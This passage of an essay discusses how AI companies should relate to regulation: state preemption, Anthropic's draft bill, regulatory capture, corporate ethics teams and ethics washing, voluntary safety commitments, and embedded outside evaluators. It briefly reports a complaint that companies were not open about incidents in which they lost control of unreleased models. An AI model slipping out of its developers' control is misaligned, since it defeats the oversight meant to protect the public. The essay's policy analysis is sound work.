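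But Congress may never pass the national law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills House committees cleared over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. A firm that opposes a state bill because Congress ought to act is often asking, in practice, for no law. It could avoid this by asking that state rules lapse only once a federal replacement is in force.

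Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organizations went further that month in a letter to Senate leaders, asking for binding standards written by the government, with states free to add stricter ones. An institutionalist doesn't have to agree about the states, because an elected Congress may legitimately decide that one standard is enough. But that standard needs real sanctions and a public body that can update it.

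Anthropic's own draft bill is a harder case. The company had been circulating the draft to lawmakers before *Politico* published it in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, acknowledges that it has good provisions on company security and also covers containment failures and automated AI research. Like the July version of FRONTIER, the draft would preempt state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but not child safety laws.

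The draft would require outside evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking a release, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of allowing one.

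An institutionalist can defend the court on the grounds that judicial review makes government more legitimate when the executive uses its powers arbitrarily. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience as the target of a capricious executive branch, and a company with that experience has good reason to want a judge to review officials' decisions. But this defense doesn't explain why the court should weigh only one side's harms, which makes enforcement harder without making it fairer.

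The ban on standards is the weakest part of the draft. It would permanently bar the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators or deciding what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could tighten the rules. Ferretti wants firms to help lawmakers update regulation as they learn more, and a statute that prevents new standards makes that harder even if every company reports its risks honestly. Responding to criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

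A company's sincerity is weak evidence that its position on a bill is right. OpenAI may have been sincere when it opposed SB 53, yet within a year it wanted the law strengthened. A firm that knows its interests often shape its judgment can still oppose a bill, preferably in public and with an alternative that addresses the same danger. But it should be much more reluctant to seek a law that makes its mistakes hard for others to correct.

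By December 2026, the proposals in Congress had moved away from what the companies wanted on preemption. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

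OpenAI endorsed the earlier FRONTIER Act in September, which doesn't commit it to the revised one. A company could support the earlier bill for both independent audits and relief from state law. A firm that mainly wanted audits can still support the revised bill, but one that mainly wanted relief from state law no longer has a reason to. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman have called for standards so that people "remain in control of the future", but this is too general to show which of the three bills they would accept.

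### The danger of capture

The main objection to the positive duty is that firms that help write rules may end up controlling them, which economists call regulatory capture. R Street, a free-market think tank, draws on the economist George Stigler, who attributed capture to the advantage that small, organized groups have in lobbying. A rule that is worth $50 million to one company might cost each of 50 million people a dollar. The company will hire lawyers to argue for the rule, but almost none of those people will write a letter opposing it.

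Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. R Street applies the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, named after the two groups that gained from American bans on Sunday liquor sales. The bans gave the Baptists a moral victory and brought the bootleggers customers. People who worry about AI for ethical reasons can likewise help pass rules that mainly protect large developers from competition. A $5 million audit takes 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. The large company can sincerely support the audit and still profit from the burden on its smaller rival. The original FRONTIER Act reduced this danger by varying its requirements with the size of the developer.

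Anderson's 2022 paper criticizes the weight of large firms in the consultation on the EU's AI Act. The Commission could say that most participants agreed on the need for action and on a precise definition of AI. But some of the largest stakeholders took part from outside the EU, so they may not have put Europeans' interests first. The proposal adopted the kind of narrow definition that stakeholders wanted. Anderson also finds that its primary aim was legal certainty for investors, which makes it unclear whom the law was for.

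Most of this evidence concerns who took part and what they could afford. It shows that companies had an opportunity for influence, but not that Google or Microsoft changed a particular article. Citizens might also want a precise definition. Still, under Ferretti's positive duty, companies would have to supply more of the expertise that gives them their advantage over ordinary citizens.

Anderson's criticism of speed also bears on Ferretti's advice to support rapid legislation. Anderson argues that the AI Act's drafters assumed society must regulate and adopt AI quickly because it develops quickly. Ferretti instead wants speed so that every firm comes under the same rule before some exploit its absence. But a short timetable still favors whoever has a draft ready, and a large developer is more likely to have one than a patients' charity.

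An institutionalist can answer part of the objection with disclosure. Companies could publish the legislative text they give to lawmakers, their political donations, and the evidence behind their claims. The Anthropic draft suggests this would help. Within days of the leak, critics had gone through its clauses and the company had promised changes. On Ferretti's premises, it would have been better if the draft had been published without a leak.

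Public expertise would reduce this dependence. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could test what a model does without taking the developer's word for it, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organizations. Legislatures can also limit companies' access while still letting them explain their technology, for example by taking their evidence in writing, giving equal time to people without lobbyists, and leaving the drafting to officials.

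But lawmakers must adopt them, and those are the people the companies are lobbying. A duty to improve government's legitimacy seems to require large firms to support limits on their own influence, which few will do while their rivals keep theirs. Inspectors who spend years inside a company may also come to see things as its staff do.

Disclosure is also limited when the developer is the only source of information. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Even if a legislature publishes everything a company tells it about such a model, outsiders cannot tell what the company left out until someone else has tested the model.

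## What corporate AI ethics teams and principles are still for

People inside the company often know what the company left out. Many AI companies employ staff to look for bias, privacy problems and other harms in their products, and publish principles for the staff to apply. If government should come first, the purpose of these staff and principles is less obvious.

Ferretti wants democratic processes to settle contested principles, so a company that publishes its own principle on a disputed matter is only proposing it, and the people its products affect are free to reject it. He does not mention ethics teams in the abstract of his 2021 article or in the Justice Everywhere post, so any account of their tasks has to draw on what he asks of firms in general.

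Ferretti's reasons for ranking self-regulation below government regulation apply even to a good corporate code, because it still has no public mandate and doesn't bind competitors. But much of an ethics team's work isn't self-regulation. Even under a complete and well-enforced AI law, someone would have to work out what the law means for a particular product.

### Work inside the company

Suppose a company sells software that scores applicants for rented flats, in a country that forbids landlords to reject people for receiving welfare benefits. The software doesn't use data on who gets benefits, but it does use the day of the month on which applicants pay their bills. Because benefits arrive on the same day for everyone, that date can indicate who receives them. An engineer checking the list of inputs would find nothing illegal, but an ethicist who knows why parliament passed the ban would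 ask what the payment date stands in for and try to get it removed. Ferretti mentions this kind of check only as a task for the public, so the idea that company insiders should do it is an inference from his premises.

The team then discovers that the model gives lower scores to tenants who once took a landlord to court over damp or broken heating. No law covers this. The company can drop court records from its own model, but its competitors probably use them too, so it should also tell the housing ministry. Ferretti asks for this second step when he says firms should give lawmakers the information they need. He doesn't ask firms to look for harms, but a firm has to look for them before it can report them.

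Meanwhile, the company's trade association testifies that its members' scores are too complex to explain to rejected applicants. The ethics team knows the engineers produce such explanations every week to fix faults in the model. The job of checking the testimony against the engineers' work follows from the limits on lobbying, though Ferretti never mentions it. Companies will probably be slowest to allow this job, because it lets one department contradict another in front of a legislature.

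Ferretti names self-regulation as a stopgap for problems the law doesn't yet cover, and someone has to write and apply the temporary rules. The scoring company could bar its model from using court records now and publish that rule as provisional. The ministry might later use it as a first draft of a regulation.

Ethics staff may not be able to do any of this. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) examines how AI ethics and governance professionals work inside technology companies. They have limited power, so they try organizational and technical practices that might win them visibility and influence. They have had some success in spreading their processes, but much less in changing products, because product teams have different incentives. For example, a manager who has promised landlords a new version by June will not welcome a question about payment dates. The study presents regulation with real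 enforcement as a remedy. Managers will listen more to an ethicist who can point to a likely fine than to one who can cite only the company's principles.

Reporting to regulators is even harder. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) describes a 2024 open letter by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind about confidentiality agreements that stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but their employers. An ethics team bound by such an agreement can't tell regulators or lawmakers about gaps it finds in the law. If firms owe lawmakers information, they should at least let their staff speak to regulators.

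### Should companies govern where states can't?

The management scholars Andreas Georg Scherer and Guido Palazzo would give companies a much larger role. Ferretti lists their theory, political corporate social responsibility, among his article's keywords. In papers from 2007 and 2011, they argue that globalization has weakened states' ability to regulate multinational companies. Companies already do some of the work of governments, such as setting labor standards for foreign suppliers, and Scherer and Palazzo want this work to be under public control. They adopt the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a rule is legitimate when those it affects could accept it in open discussion. One of their examples is the Forest Stewardship Council, where timber companies, environmental groups and others jointly set forestry standards.

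This is a better reply to the legitimacy argument than it may seem. Instead of deciding about court records by itself, the scoring company could bring together tenants' unions, landlords and disability groups and accept their answer. Ferretti can hardly dismiss such a procedure, because it isn't much less formal than the one behind the Montreal Declaration, which he gives as an example of a legitimate process.

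The stability argument is a stronger objection. A timber company that finds the forestry standards too expensive can leave the council, and the scoring company can stop convening its panel. The scoring company would also have chosen the panel's members and paid for its meetings. Ferretti could therefore treat joint deliberation as the best kind of self-regulation and still ask what the company is doing to turn the result into law. Scherer and Palazzo's case is strongest where there is no real prospect of such a law, for instance when a supplier's workers live under a government that does not intend to protect them.

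Maclure and Morin-Martel stay closer to Ferretti. In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, they put the design of organizations ahead of getting individual practitioners to absorb ethical principles. Requiring a written explanation of what each new data source might be a proxy for, before anyone adds it, would probably help tenants more than giving every engineer a fairness course. But they think even promising methods of this kind need binding law behind them to be effective.

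Their disagreement with Ferretti would matter to a company deciding whether to spend its last $500,000 on a review process or on helping a ministry draft a bill. The bill comes first in his ranking. Still, the company will need some review process to comply with the law once it passes, so money spent on one would not be wasted.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi reached a similar position after years of supporting self-regulation. In *The End of an Era* (2021), he recalls often arguing for it as a first step, to be followed by others, including legal ones. Companies could move faster than legislatures and prevent some disasters before any law existed. He served on the council that Google set up in 2014 to deal with the EU court ruling on the "right to be forgotten", and thinks it had some success. He also served on Google's 2019 AI ethics council, which lasted only days. By 2021 he had concluded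 that self-regulation had failed, mainly because top management was unwilling or unable to change its strategy, and that law should replace it as soon as possible.

Floridi still leaves companies a role he calls soft ethics, which means doing more than an acceptable law requires, such as paying staff above the legal minimum. He thinks soft ethics also has a role where the law is absent or ambiguous, as it is for most of the scoring company's problems.

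Floridi changed his mind because of how companies behaved, and he might still recommend codes if companies had followed theirs. Ferretti's ranking doesn't depend on bad behavior, because even a company with a spotless record has no mandate to settle a public dispute. In a later paper, Floridi denies that soft law, meaning rules without legal force, is inherently flawed. He thinks there are now so many such rules that they are weakening the conditions they need to work.

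Floridi also says the years of self-regulation gave legislators some help. He sat with industry representatives on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which supplied the ethical framework for the AI Act, and doesn't regret the collaboration. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, writing in *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites a less flattering account of the group, in which corporate members insisted, after months of discussion about uses of AI that should be off limits, that the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" be removed from the document. Both accounts may well be accurate, since companies can contribute a good deal to a framework while removing the parts that would restrict them most.

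### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Google's 2019 council has become the standard example of ethics washing. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's developers could ignore. Google dissolved it nine days after announcing it, following protests about its membership. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, argue that the real purpose of such boards is political, to prevent regulation or reduce its scope.

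Bietti's criticisms in *Technology Ethics in Action* extend from ethics boards to in-house philosophers, who can advise on a product but can hardly propose limits that threaten the business model. Apple barred its philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances, and Google fired the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell after they criticized its technology and pressed for change. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process. Even successful ethics work worries Bietti, because a company that visibly fixes a biased algorithm may persuade the public that the question of whether the police should use it at all has been settled.

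In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) rejects the conclusion that ethics in companies is worthless. She uses "ethics bashing" to mean the habit of reducing moral philosophy to the boards and codes that companies have made in its name. Critics who tell companies to forget ethics and obey the law overlook that people need moral reasoning to decide what the law should demand and how to interpret it. Calling an ethics board a fraud is also a moral criticism. Bietti's own view of morality leads her to favor effective laws and strong outside checks, which is roughly Ferretti's conclusion too.

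Delacroix and Wagner call ethics the "critical best friend" of legal regulation. They take British health care as a model, because professional ethics and law have developed together there, and examine a Quebec bill that would have brought computing under the licensing rules for engineers. The bill suggests that licensing is one way to protect ethics staff. An AI ethicist who refuses to approve a model can usually cite only the company's own principles, which the company can rewrite. If she were licensed, she could tell her employer that her license was at stake, as a structural engineer can when she refuses to approve a bridge.

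Outsiders still need some way to tell a working ethics office from a decorative one. Biddle and colleagues judge ethics washing by whether a company's conduct matches the commitments it advertises, and leave motives aside because outsiders can observe conduct more easily. An office is merely symbolic, they argue, if it has no power in the organization. Drawing on a 1971 theory of power within organizations, they set three conditions, all of which an office must meet to some degree:

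- It copes with uncertainty that matters to the company. At the scoring company, it might anticipate how tenants and courts will react to a new model.
- The company can't easily replace it. An office fails here if the legal department could take over its work next week.
- It is central, in that its work connects with that of other teams and the company would soon be in trouble without it.

Google's council failed the last condition plainly, since its end disrupted nothing.

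Biddle and colleagues turn this into questions that a journalist or regulator could ask. Do projects need the ethics office's approval, and has the office ever refused it? Do other teams comply? How large is the office's budget, and can the company fire its members? They argue that a company that advertises its ethics office owes good-faith answers. If the company won't answer, outsiders have some reason to suspect ethics washing, though there may be another explanation.

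They also suggest that an ethics office might get such power from customers and campaigners, from government regulation, or from people the company needs to keep, such as major investors and engineers with scarce skills. They expect all of these sources to be hard to sustain, but regulation has an advantage because regulators can often get information that the public can't. Ferretti could therefore also argue that a company should support laws that make its ethics staff's work necessary if it wants their authority to survive a change of chief executive.

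But a powerful ethics office can still fail. Biddle and colleagues describe one with too few staff to monitor a huge company, another that skips its reviews when a deadline approaches, and a third that uses its authority to cover up misconduct. Their conditions concern whether other departments have to listen to the office, so an office could meet them by being very good at getting doubtful products past regulators. The conditions can also be too strict, as Biddle and colleagues partly concede. They would classify an office that only puts up posters as symbolic, even if the posters prompted a researcher to notice a harm.

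Ferretti's legitimacy argument raises a different concern, that an ethics office could have too much power. Suppose the scoring company's office alone decides which tenants' histories count against them across half the country's rental market. It easily passes the test, but a private company is now deciding a question that belongs to the public. An institutionalist should want an ethics office that can overrule a product manager but defers to public decisions.

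### A promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. In February 2026 it revised that policy and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. It also observed that American policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

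This is very close to what we would expect from the stability argument. The promise bound one company, nobody could enforce it, and the company withdrew it when keeping it seemed likely to put the company behind. Anthropic gave a version of Ferretti's reasoning, but he concludes from it that firms should seek a rule that binds everyone. Dropping the promise is easier to defend if the company then works hard for such a rule. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated later that year, with its permanent ban on Commerce Department standards, was a weak substitute.

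The promise was still useful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. Floridi had hoped that companies would use voluntary rules to try out solutions for legislators, and that seems to have happened here. Legislators can learn from such rules even though companies can abandon them at any time.

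### Outside assessors

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

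People with this much access could notice if a company quietly stopped following its voluntary safety policy, and they could tell the public. But their access doesn't make it harder for the company to abandon the policy openly, as Anthropic did in February.

The terms on publication should at least let assessors disclose that they disagreed with a redaction, since readers can't judge for themselves whether it was narrow. Delay can be as serious as redaction. A report published two months after a dangerous model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

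Anthropic likened METR's staff to bank examiners who work on a bank's premises. But a bank doesn't invite its examiners, who work for public agencies that can order it to change its conduct. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can mainly publish what it finds.

As a middle course, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, because legislatures lack the technical knowledge to do all the work themselves. Companies might be able to choose their regulator, but they would have to use one. Although Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, *Regulatory Markets* argues plainly that relying too much on self-regulation fails to hold companies to democratic demands. For an institutionalist, the present assessors are most valuable as a trial that shows legislators how much access an assessor needs, so that they can then make that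 access compulsory.

### Who decides that better law is out of reach?

Ferretti permits self-regulation only when companies can't improve the law, but he doesn't specify who should judge that. If each company judges for itself, his ranking may not restrain any of them, because an executive who would rather write the rules can simply claim that improving the law is impossible.

A company's record provides some check on its claim that legislation was impossible. A firm that lobbied against a bill can't fairly cite the bill's defeat as proof. A company that makes this claim should be able to name the rule it asked for, whom it asked, and what answer it got. People who gain nothing from the company being unregulated, such as a bill's sponsors or tenants' unions, can then dispute its account.

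Such judgments also go out of date. Anthropic's pessimism about federal regulation was reasonable in February 2026, less than a year after the House voted to suspend most state AI laws. By December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. A company that turns to self-regulation because a legislature is stuck should set a date to reassess the prospects for legislation, and check whether another legislature is willing to act in the meantime.

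An ethics team could keep this record, but the team works for the company whose excuse it would examine, so the company should also publish the record. The principle that Biddle and colleagues apply to ethics offices also applies here. If the scoring company advertises its ban on court records as responsible self-regulation, it owes the public an account of what it told the housing ministry about those records, and when.
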